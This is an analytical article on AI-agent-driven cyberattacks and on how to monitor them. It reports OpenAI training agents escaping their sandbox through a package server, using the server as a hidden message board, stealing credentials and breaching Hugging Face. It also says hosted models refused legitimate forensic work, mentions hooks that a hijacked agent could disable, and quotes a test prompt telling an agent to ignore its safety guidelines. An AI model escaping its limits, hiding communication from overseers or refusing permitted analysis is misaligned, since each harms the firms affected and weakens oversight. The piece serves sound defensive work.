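Hugging Face could describe the attack in such detail mainly because it obtained some of the agents' own logs. While stopping the intrusion, its team retrieved them from the outside computer the agents had been using, then matched them with records from its own servers. Few victims will be able to get such logs. Hugging Face's own records would have shown what reached its systems but much less of what the agents tried elsewhere. The total of 17,600 actions includes only those that investigators could recover.

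The log had too many entries for anyone to read quickly, so Hugging Face had language-model agents go through it to rebuild the sequence of events, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

noze reports that a simple text search, without decoding, found only a quarter of the exposed secrets, because the agents had encoded much of what they collected. A firm that cancelled only the credentials found this way could have left the other three-quarters working. Hugging Face reduced that risk by replacing credentials even for servers that the agents had not directly reached.

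The company first tried to do this analysis with leading commercial models through their providers' online services, but the providers' safety systems blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack code. ZenML names the models as Claude Opus and Fable, and Hatagale says they refused a large part of the work. To learn what a hostile program did, investigators have to submit it and ask for an explanation. Attackers who want to improve the program might send the same request, so the text alone doesn't show who is asking.

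Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai. It ran the model on its own servers, which also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company. It now advises other firms to choose and test such a model before an incident, but stresses that it isn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

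A firm could instead arrange special access in advance. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their most capable security models to approved users through dedicated programmes. Lee doubts that an exception process is a dependable fallback. Whichever route a firm chooses, it could test the model on real malicious files to find out whether the model will analyse them, since harmless samples might not trigger a refusal.

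The refusals slowed the investigation but don't explain the late response. Hugging Face's own triage had already identified the attack, but no one was alerted.

It was also unclear how far the evidence could be trusted. Lee says the agents left behind monologues and pieces of benchmark code that looked like rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. Responders could not reliably tell this material from real threats, so they rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies. A model analysing the evidence could also mistake such material for a real threat and report it. Matching the agents' logs with Hugging Face's own records provided some protection, because a command that actually ran on its servers would often appear in those records too.

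### What OpenAI noticed

OpenAI described its side of the incident on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the dates from the video. (Earlier accounts call the exercise an evaluation, but the talk described training runs.)

The trouble began on 8 May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, when an agent received a task that it could not complete without internet access. It tried and failed to attack Artifactory, the server that supplied software packages, but found that it could save files there. A few days later, another agent was missing a file for its task and left a note on the server asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found the note, and the server became an informal message board.

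On 26 May, agents used Artifactory to reach the internet indirectly. On 26 June, they gained the ability to run commands on the Artifactory server. Their activity overloaded the server on 4 July, 39 days after they first reached the internet. In Willison's timeline, the resulting outage was the first event that made OpenAI act. OpenAI revoked the stolen credentials, deleted the messages and repaired the flaw.

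Despite the repair, the agents had another way to exchange messages by 8 July. Over the following days they compromised Artifactory again and spread into other OpenAI systems. OpenAI identified this second attack on 19 July. Hugging Face had published its disclosure three days earlier, and OpenAI had contacted the company to ask whether it was affected, without realising that its own agents were responsible.

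On 20 July, OpenAI made a routine request for Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that had turned up in OpenAI's internal investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the intruder had used them. The companies traced the attack to its source because their two lists of credentials matched, not because of an alert at either company.

Detection should have been easier for OpenAI, because the agents were its own. Willison's timeline doesn't mention any alert from software that read the agents' sessions or messages. Such software might have struggled with individual sessions anyway, because an agent that leaves a note about a missing file looks like a minor oddity. The credentials and techniques that made the later attacks possible passed between agents through the shared server, so a detector would have had to track them across sessions.

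An administrator could also have found the message board the way the agents did, by browsing the server's file listings. Anyone who looked there in May would have found notes that no software package should contain. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* makes the related point that blocking the internet doesn't close every way out of a sandbox. It advises firms to plan defences for the channels that a sandbox leaves open, such as telemetry and internet address lookups.

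The SANS Internet Storm Center also warned readers in July to be sceptical of OpenAI's story, because an account of a model breaking out of its sandbox advertises the model's capabilities. Hugging Face's reconstruction has since supported the part about its own systems. Willison's timeline relies on OpenAI's account of what happened inside the company in May and June. However, a company trying to impress customers would be unlikely to reveal that an outage alerted it.

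### Are the existing rules enough?

Elastic, the SIEM vendor, argues that its customers already have rules for the kinds of behaviour seen in this attack. Elastic lists about 50, of which 22 concern cloud services and the software that manages groups of servers. It recommends concentrating on four outcomes. The right-hand column below adds harmless events that could look similar:

| Outcome to watch for | Harmless event that could look similar |
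|---|---|
| A program that processes data starts a command shell or a download tool | A data format that needs an extra tool |
| A program collects credentials from files or settings | A deployment script that loads the keys it needs |
| Someone uses a credential in an unusual way, for example to list many secrets | A new automated job on its first run |
| A new program or an AI tool contacts an unusual address | A developer's assistant that opens unfamiliar documentation |

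Elastic sensibly advises keeping these rules on even when the program responsible is an approved agent.

The mapping is weak evidence that the rules would have been enough. Elastic sells the rules and doesn't claim that they provide complete coverage. It combined public descriptions of the attack with mock data and replayed them through its own correlation tool. The replay shows that the tool can combine suitable alerts into a coherent account of an attack, but it can't show how the rules would have performed amid Hugging Face's ordinary traffic or how many false alarms they would have raised that weekend.

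The first row of the table also starts too late. Hatagale reports that in their earliest access, the agents got a Hugging Face server to return the contents of files without running any new program. A rule triggered by a shell starting would not have fired until the agents ran code later, and by then they could already have used the credentials in those files.

Hugging Face's experience supports Elastic's position better than the replay does, because several of its existing tools produced signals during a real attack. The SANS Internet Storm Center likewise finds the individual moves familiar and says that the new element is an operator this fast and autonomous. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) sounds more pessimistic and says that traditional detection and response tools struggle against such agents. The two positions are compatible, because conventional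 rules can recognise a stolen credential or a strange process but don't identify which of several thousand minor events is urgent enough to call someone outside working hours.

Hatagale, whose employer sells security testing, proposes a better trial than Elastic's. A firm would replay the recorded attack against its own tools and count the actions up to the first alert. It would then run a normal data-processing job to see whether that triggers the same alert. The count should start when the agents entered Hugging Face, because most of the first 4,900 or so actions happened earlier, in places that company's tools could not monitor. An early alert would be encouraging only if its severity were high enough to page someone.

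Elastic and the Cloud Security Alliance also list signs that an intruder is an agent. It may repeat a command that has already worked, follow a skilled move with a malformed one, pursue many paths at once or search for the names of benchmarks. Elastic recommends using these signs as context, not as a reason to block anything. That seems right, because a broken script also repeats itself, and a list drawn largely from one incident may describe OpenAI's test agents better than a criminal's. The signs would be most useful after an alert, because responders who suspect an agent know that it won't stop overnight and may have left misleading traces.

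### How long did the intrusions go unnoticed?

Two months before the Hugging Face break-in, the security company Sysdig recorded a much faster attack, according to Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real*. On 10 May, an attacker broke into a public notebook, a web page for running code. An AI agent then apparently used two stolen cloud credentials to carry out the rest of the attack. The attack went from the notebook to copying a database in less than an hour, with requests coming from 11 network addresses.

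The table compares when agents gained access with when someone noticed. It treats the two compromises of OpenAI's server separately:

| Intrusion | Access | Who noticed | When | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public notebook and database | 10 May | Sysdig's researchers | Recorded on 10 May | Perhaps less than a day |
| OpenAI's package server | 26 June, when agents could run commands | OpenAI, after an outage | 4 July | 8 days |
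| OpenAI's package server and other systems | From 8 July | OpenAI, during an investigation | 19 July | Up to 11 days |
| Hugging Face | About 11 July | Its monitoring software, then its staff | Staff by 13 July | Up to two and a half days |

Publication dates would give a different ranking. Hugging Face told the public three days after the agents' last action. OpenAI named itself as the source on 21 July and gave most of the detail about its own servers on 5 August, a month after the outage. Measuring detection by announcement date would make OpenAI look much slower than it was, and would count the time Hugging Face's lawyers and writers took as a delay in its monitoring.

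The delays aren't obviously longer than the eleven days Cloudflare took to learn of the Drift theft. But the last three rows of the table belong to one chain of events at two companies, so there are only two independent cases, too few for a meaningful average.

The selection also favours intrusions that were found quickly. An intrusion enters the table only if somebody discovers it and publishes it, so a break-in from May that takes a year to find can't appear until 2027. Because the table leaves out undetected intrusions, it can't be used to estimate the share of agent intrusions that monitoring catches.

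These incidents show that agents can work their way through a company's systems for days without a person directing each step, and that a developer with every opportunity to watch its own agents can miss their activity for weeks. It is harder to say whether another attacker's agents would be as conspicuous as these, which made thousands of failed attempts. An agent told to be careful might make only a few dozen, leaving monitoring software far less evidence to add up.

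The attack that Sysdig recorded left the least time to respond. Hugging Face's new rule is to page someone within minutes of a serious alert. If the alert came halfway through a 50-minute intrusion and the responder took ten minutes to reach a computer, they would have about 15 minutes to understand the attack and stop it.

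## Should agent monitoring be added to existing tools or built separately?

Hugging Face's tools detected the intruding agents, but the alert didn't reach the staff in time. A security team that wants to do better can spend its budget in three main ways: extend its existing SIEM and EDR, build a separate system that reads agent sessions, or concentrate on checking actions before they happen and treat detection as a backup.

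In practice, firms mix these approaches. Uber built a separate system but also blocks some prompts with a hook, and Microsoft's extended tools can also block actions. People disagree mainly about which approach to rely on most.

### The case for extending existing tools

An attack rarely stays inside the agent's session. In the refund case, the agent's transcript contains the tool call, the database log contains the query, and the directory shows who owns the account. An analyst with all three in one SIEM can follow the theft without moving between systems. Microsoft makes this argument for Defender, its family of security products. Defender joins related alerts into one incident and shows what else the attacker could reach. In May, Microsoft (2026) also announced a map linking each agent to its device, MCP servers, identities and the cloud resources those identities can reach.

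The firm also already has people who answer SIEM alerts. A separate system needs its own way to alert them, and someone can set the wrong severity there too.

Most importantly, session monitoring covers only a firm's own agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, so a system like Uber's would have recorded none of their sessions, even if it had been installed on every Hugging Face laptop. Hugging Face's conventional tools did detect the attack.

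### The case for a separate system

A SIEM works on single events with fixed fields, but recognizing the ticket theft requires reading the developer's request, the ticket and the later tool calls together. Uber therefore keeps whole sessions and has a language model read them. Its sensor covers agents from several makers, and Uber can add support for another agent without waiting for a SIEM vendor. A separate store also makes it easier to keep private transcripts away from the many people who can search a SIEM.

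Li and colleagues have published the source code of Uber's sensor and detector, so another firm wouldn't have to start from nothing. But it would need engineers to repair the sensor when agent makers change their files, and someone to write down the company policies that the detector uses.

### The case for control at the moment of action

Detection often comes too late, as Uber found with its exposed credentials. In January, Microsoft (2026) argued that firms need to check agents while they run, as well as when developers build them. *The SOC Is Entering the Age of Agentic AI* (Vasudevan, 2026) also urges security teams to move from detecting suspicious activity afterwards to governing it.

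Some controls can block an attack without detecting it. Vaughan (2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, uses the operating system's built-in sandboxing to restrict file and network access. If the sandbox allows connections only to approved sites, the assistant can't send AWS keys to an attacker's website, whatever the ticket says.

Detection helps a firm decide what to forbid. Uber added its credential hook after its detector had found hundreds of exposed secrets. Without those findings, it might have spent the effort on a rarer problem. A firm that relies on controls also needs enough detection to learn when one has failed. OpenAI's agents escaped through the one server their sandbox could reach, and the company did not act on the problem until after an outage.

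### What Microsoft Defender covers

Defender is a useful test of extension because Microsoft sells the EDR, the SIEM (called Sentinel), the directory and many of the agents. Agent 365, its system for registering and managing agents, links them. Scalzi's November account and Microsoft's documentation give roughly this coverage:

| Agents | What Defender does |
|---|---|
| Built in Copilot Studio, which needs little programming | Checks each tool call before it runs and can block it; raises additional kinds of alert |
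| Built in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developers | Provides the core functions below, plus additional kinds of alert |
| Built in Agent Builder, part of Microsoft 365 Copilot | Provides the core functions: listing, alerts, investigation and some blocking |
| Built elsewhere with the Agent 365 development kit | Provides the core functions |
| Certain agents on Windows computers | Checks for prompt injection and can block it |
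| Other recognised agents on employees' computers | Lists them |

Microsoft 365 Copilot itself is missing from the table. Purview, Microsoft's data protection product, stores Copilot's audit log, and a firm needs a separate connector to bring that log into Sentinel.

Sources differ on how much Defender can block. Microsoft's overview describes real-time checks of prompts, tool calls and results for all agents managed through Agent 365. Trent describes checks at a gateway in *Runtime Protection for Agents*, and explains in a follow-up that they apply only to tools on Microsoft's Work IQ servers or on MCP servers that the firm has registered with Agent 365. If Trent is right, a registered agent could call an unregistered tool unchecked.

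For local agents, Defender mainly uses hooks, which Microsoft says let it inspect the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs, and each result. In the ticket theft, Defender would have a chance to intervene when the ticket arrived, again before the assistant opened the credentials file, and again before it contacted the attacker's website.

The list of protected agents is short and changes quickly. Microsoft started with Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. Scalzi adds Codex CLI and the GitHub Copilot app. Appel's setup guide lists six programs or extensions but not Codex CLI. In June, Miller (2026) called the range "narrow but important" in *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint*.

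Defender can inspect the traffic between some agents without hooks and their models. Appel lists OpenClaw, Ollama Desktop and two ChatGPT desktop programs. This inspection doesn't work with programs that accept only a particular security certificate, because they refuse a connection that a monitor has opened. It also doesn't support HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's main protocol.

Cursor, the editor in the Jira attack, isn't on any of these protection lists, although it has hooks. Microsoft does list it among the agents Defender can find. A firm that uses Cursor would therefore see the program in its inventory and have the usual EDR records, but it wouldn't see the ticket or the tool calls. Local protection also requires Windows, so Uber couldn't use it on its MacBooks.

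Microsoft Defender's inventory of agents is growing faster than its protection for them. Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026) reports that Microsoft announced support for 35 more local agents in October, bringing the total to 60. But Microsoft notes that local discovery doesn't provide alerts or assess an agent's settings. Defender also makes only one entry for each combination of user, device and agent type, so if a developer runs Claude Code in 15 project folders, it appears once, even if it has different tools in each.

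Purview may fill some of these gaps. Help Net Security's *Microsoft responds to security challenges facing code, AI agents, and models* (2026) describes planned previews of audit logs and data protection for Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Codex and OpenClaw.

### Settings and licences

Administrators turn on the main functions under "Security for AI" in the Defender portal. They also need to connect Microsoft 365's logs and, for Copilot Studio agents, change settings in Power Platform. Microsoft warns that the Power Platform step may involve other administrators. A separate option collects excerpts from prompts so that analysts can read the text associated with an alert.

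The default rule for managed agents only audits, meaning it records actions without blocking them. To block actions, the firm has to create a separate rule. Scalzi suggests one rule that covers every agent with all protections on. Trent would start with auditing and block only clear threats, such as a secret in a tool call. Trent's approach seems safer, because Microsoft's documentation gives no false positive rate and any mistakes would affect every agent at once under Scalzi's rule.

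Two further settings apply to local agents. `AiAgentProtection` controls inspection through hooks, and `AiAgentNetworkInspection` controls traffic inspection. Administrators can set each to audit, block or off. For hooks, Microsoft recommends auditing a few computers, reviewing the alerts for one to two weeks, then extending the audit to more computers before blocking anything.

In audit mode, Defender gives every local alert the lowest severity, "Informational". If a firm pages its staff only for serious alerts, an attack during the trial could succeed while a correct alert goes unread, much as happened at Hugging Face.

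Appel shows how to test the protection with a prepared prompt that tells the agent to ignore its safety guidelines. If Defender blocks the prompt, the administrator knows that the hook works. The waffle ticket contained no such obvious phrases, so the test gives little indication of whether Defender would catch it.

Scalzi and Appel both report that local protection still requires Defender's beta updates, and Appel advises against installing those widely. A firm can try the protection on a few computers but shouldn't yet rely on it across the company.

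The functions for managed agents also require an Agent 365 licence, either as an add-on to an existing plan or as part of Microsoft 365 E7. E7 also includes Copilot, the Entra Suite and the older E5 plan (Microsoft, 2026). For local protection, Defender for Endpoint Plan 2 or E5 is enough, according to Appel.

In October, Microsoft announced a function called Dynamic Agent Risk, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises*. It will reassess each agent's risk as it changes, using signals from identities, data, devices, networks and the cloud. A firm could then restrict a risky agent without locking out the employee, for example by letting the agent read data but not write it. This would be a strong argument for extending existing tools, because a session reader alone has neither those signals nor the power to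 change permissions. So far, though, the argument rests on Microsoft's description of its own product.

### Exabeam and Securonix

Exabeam is one of two SIEM vendors specialising in behaviour analytics that have also extended their products to agents. Help Net Security's *Exabeam brings AI-assisted security investigations to data that must stay on-premises* reports Exabeam's claim that its Agent Behavior Analytics can put prompts, tool calls and actions from Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's service for companies, on one timeline and detect "rogue agents and behavioral drift". Exabeam has also added collectors for ChatGPT, Gemini and GitHub Copilot to its on-premises SIEM.

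Help Net Security's *Securonix enhances Unified Defense SIEM with AI agent detection* describes a broader product in less specific terms. Securonix says it applies behaviour analytics to people and non-human identities to find risky tool calls, unusual prompts and unapproved agents. The company names Microsoft Copilot as one source but describes the others only as "widely used" assistants and developer tools.

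Exabeam is clearer about what it collects, while Securonix promises to detect more kinds of problem. Neither announcement gives a recall or false positive rate for agents, or cites an independent test. Exabeam's main figure comes from its own staff, who found that its AI investigator handles a case in 10 minutes instead of five hours. That measures investigation speed, not whether the product raises the right alerts. Both companies also have to overcome the problem that baselines work poorly for agents whose work changes every day.

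### Who controls the records?

Each design relies on records that someone else can change. Uber's sensor reads files that agent makers design, and Defender's hooks also depend on those companies. Microsoft both runs its cloud agents and writes their logs, an arrangement that left customers with incomplete Copilot records in 2025.

The *AI Agent Blog* of NEOX Networks, which sells network monitoring equipment, argues that network traffic provides a record independent of the agent's own account. Traffic can independently show that a laptop contacted a website, but if it is encrypted, it won't show the prompt or the contents of a file unless the firm decrypts it.

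Hooks can also be vulnerable to tampering. Microsoft protects Defender's setting against unauthorised changes, but Cisco's *GitHub Copilot CLI* describes a security connector that writes its hook file into the project folder. Coding agents usually have permission to edit files there, so a hijacked agent might be able to disable the hook.

A firm could compare the two designs by having an agent carry out 100 known actions, including attempts to delete its history and edit its hooks, and then checking each product's records against an independent trace of the computer's activity. If one product's records lack 20 of the actions and the other's lack two, the firm has good reason to trust the second more.

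### Will agent makers offer stable hooks?

More agents now have hooks, but the hooks differ. Cisco, which has to support many agents, reports that Claude Code can pause before a tool call and ask the user to approve it. Codex has no equivalent prompt, so Cisco's software has to downgrade decisions that call for confirmation. With Copilot CLI, Cisco's setup has to be run inside each project, so new projects start without protection.

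Network inspection is a weak substitute. CrowdStrike's *Network Inspection* describes a version that reports problems but cannot block them, ignores attached files, and skips any event larger than 1 MiB (about a million bytes). If each event contains the whole conversation so far and each tool result adds 40 kilobytes, events would exceed the limit after about 26 results, and the tool would skip every event after that.

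Uber's method may be even more fragile, because agent makers have little reason to keep their internal history files in the same format. They have more reason to maintain published hooks, because business customers depend on them. This favours hooks for now, though agent makers could still change or remove them.

To choose between extending existing tools and building separate ones, a firm could run the same 20 staged attacks after every agent update for six months and count how often each collection method breaks and how many days each repair takes. A method that breaks often but is fixed within a day may be better than one that breaks once and takes a month to fix.

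### Does the detector need the rest of the SIEM?

Uber's results suggest that a detector can do quite well without SIEM data, since ADR caught 28 of the 42 attacks on its benchmark without any. But those attacks happened within agent sessions, and the benchmark doesn't show whether logs from other systems would have revealed some of the 14 that ADR missed.

Uber's own security testers triggered some of ADR's production alerts, and Li and colleagues conclude that the system needs more information about users' roles. A company directory could supply that information, and many SIEMs already use one. The detector might still raise an alert about a tester, but it could mark the activity as probably authorised.

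The clearest test would be for the firm to run the detector on the same sessions twice, once with the sessions alone and once with the related logins, database queries and job roles added. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison by removing source code. If the added data produced only a few more correct decisions, a separate system that sends its alerts to the SIEM would be enough. If it changed many decisions, the sessions and logs should be in the same place.

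### What does a session cost?

ADR cost $0.024 per session on Uber's benchmark. Microsoft has listed a price of $0.0008 per 1,000 tokens for Defender for AI Services, which scans AI applications on its cloud (agents built in Foundry are free). A session with 140 kilobytes of text contains about 35,000 tokens, at four characters per token, so scanning it once would cost

35 × $0.0008 = $0.028

If the service also counted the conversation each time the agent resent it, the 2,030 kilobytes would cost about $0.41. This price doesn't apply to coding assistants on laptops, but it shows that a buyer needs to know exactly what the vendor counts.

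Staff will often cost more than the software. Suppose three engineers maintain a separate system for a total of $600,000 a year. At 10,000 sessions a day, this adds $0.16 to the cost of each session, almost seven times the cost of ADR's models. At 100 sessions a day, it adds more than $16. A small firm would need a very good reason to build its own system.

False alarms are expensive too. If an analyst costs $60 an hour and spends five minutes on an alert, each alert costs $5, as much as running ADR on 208 sessions. One false alarm in every 100 sessions would add $0.05 per session, about twice what ADR costs to run.

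The fairest measure would be total monthly cost, including licences, storage and salaries, divided by the number of staged attacks the firm caught in time. Cost per session alone makes a cheap detector look good even if it catches no attacks.

### Dependence on one supplier

Microsoft's design works best for a firm that buys nearly everything from Microsoft. Suppose only half of a firm's sessions run on agents that Defender can inspect, and that attacks are spread evenly across all sessions. Even if Defender caught 80% of attacks in the sessions it inspected, it would catch only 40% overall:

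0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

A separate system that covered every session and caught 67% would perform much better than Defender here. Defender would perform better if the firm used only agents that Defender supports. The share of sessions covered can matter more than the quality of the detector, and a firm can measure that share from its inventory and usage logs.

A firm can extend its existing tools without adopting all of one vendor's products. CrowdStrike's *Falcon AIDR Now Protects Copilot Studio Agents and Claude Code* describes a product that connects to Copilot Studio and checks tool calls in place of Microsoft's detector. The firm would still depend on Microsoft to keep that connection open. Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* reports that Microsoft's new security platform has more than 500 connectors to other providers, although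 a connector may carry much less detail than Microsoft's own records.

A firm that builds its own system also depends on suppliers. ADR used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to judge sessions, and its upkeep depends on a few engineers who could leave. Before committing to either design, a firm could export a month of sessions and its detection rules, then load them into another product. It could then estimate how hard it would be to switch from the number of days this took and the fields that were lost.

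### Running both designs on the same work

Li and colleagues compared ADR with three other agent detectors, none of which was a SIEM or EDR product. Their results therefore don't show whether building a separate system works better than adding agent monitoring to existing tools.

A firm could compare Defender and Uber's published sensor directly by running both on the same computers for a month. Developers could work normally, because Defender's audit mode doesn't interfere with sessions, while testers staged attacks that both products could record. Claude Code would be the natural agent to start with, because both support it. Uber ran its sensor on MacBooks and Defender's local protection needs Windows, so engineers might first have to adapt the sensor to Windows.

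The firm would record which attacks each product caught, how many harmless sessions it flagged and whether each alert came before the data left. It should then repeat some of the attacks with Defender in block mode, because an audit can't show whether blocking stops the theft or the agent finds another way to finish it.

If a firm tests two products on 100 staged attacks, only the attacks that one product catches and the other misses help show which is better at detection. Suppose there are 20 such attacks, and one product catches 15 of them and the other catches 5. If the products were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. A split of 12 to 8 or more uneven would occur about half the time, so with that result the firm would do better to choose on cost and coverage.
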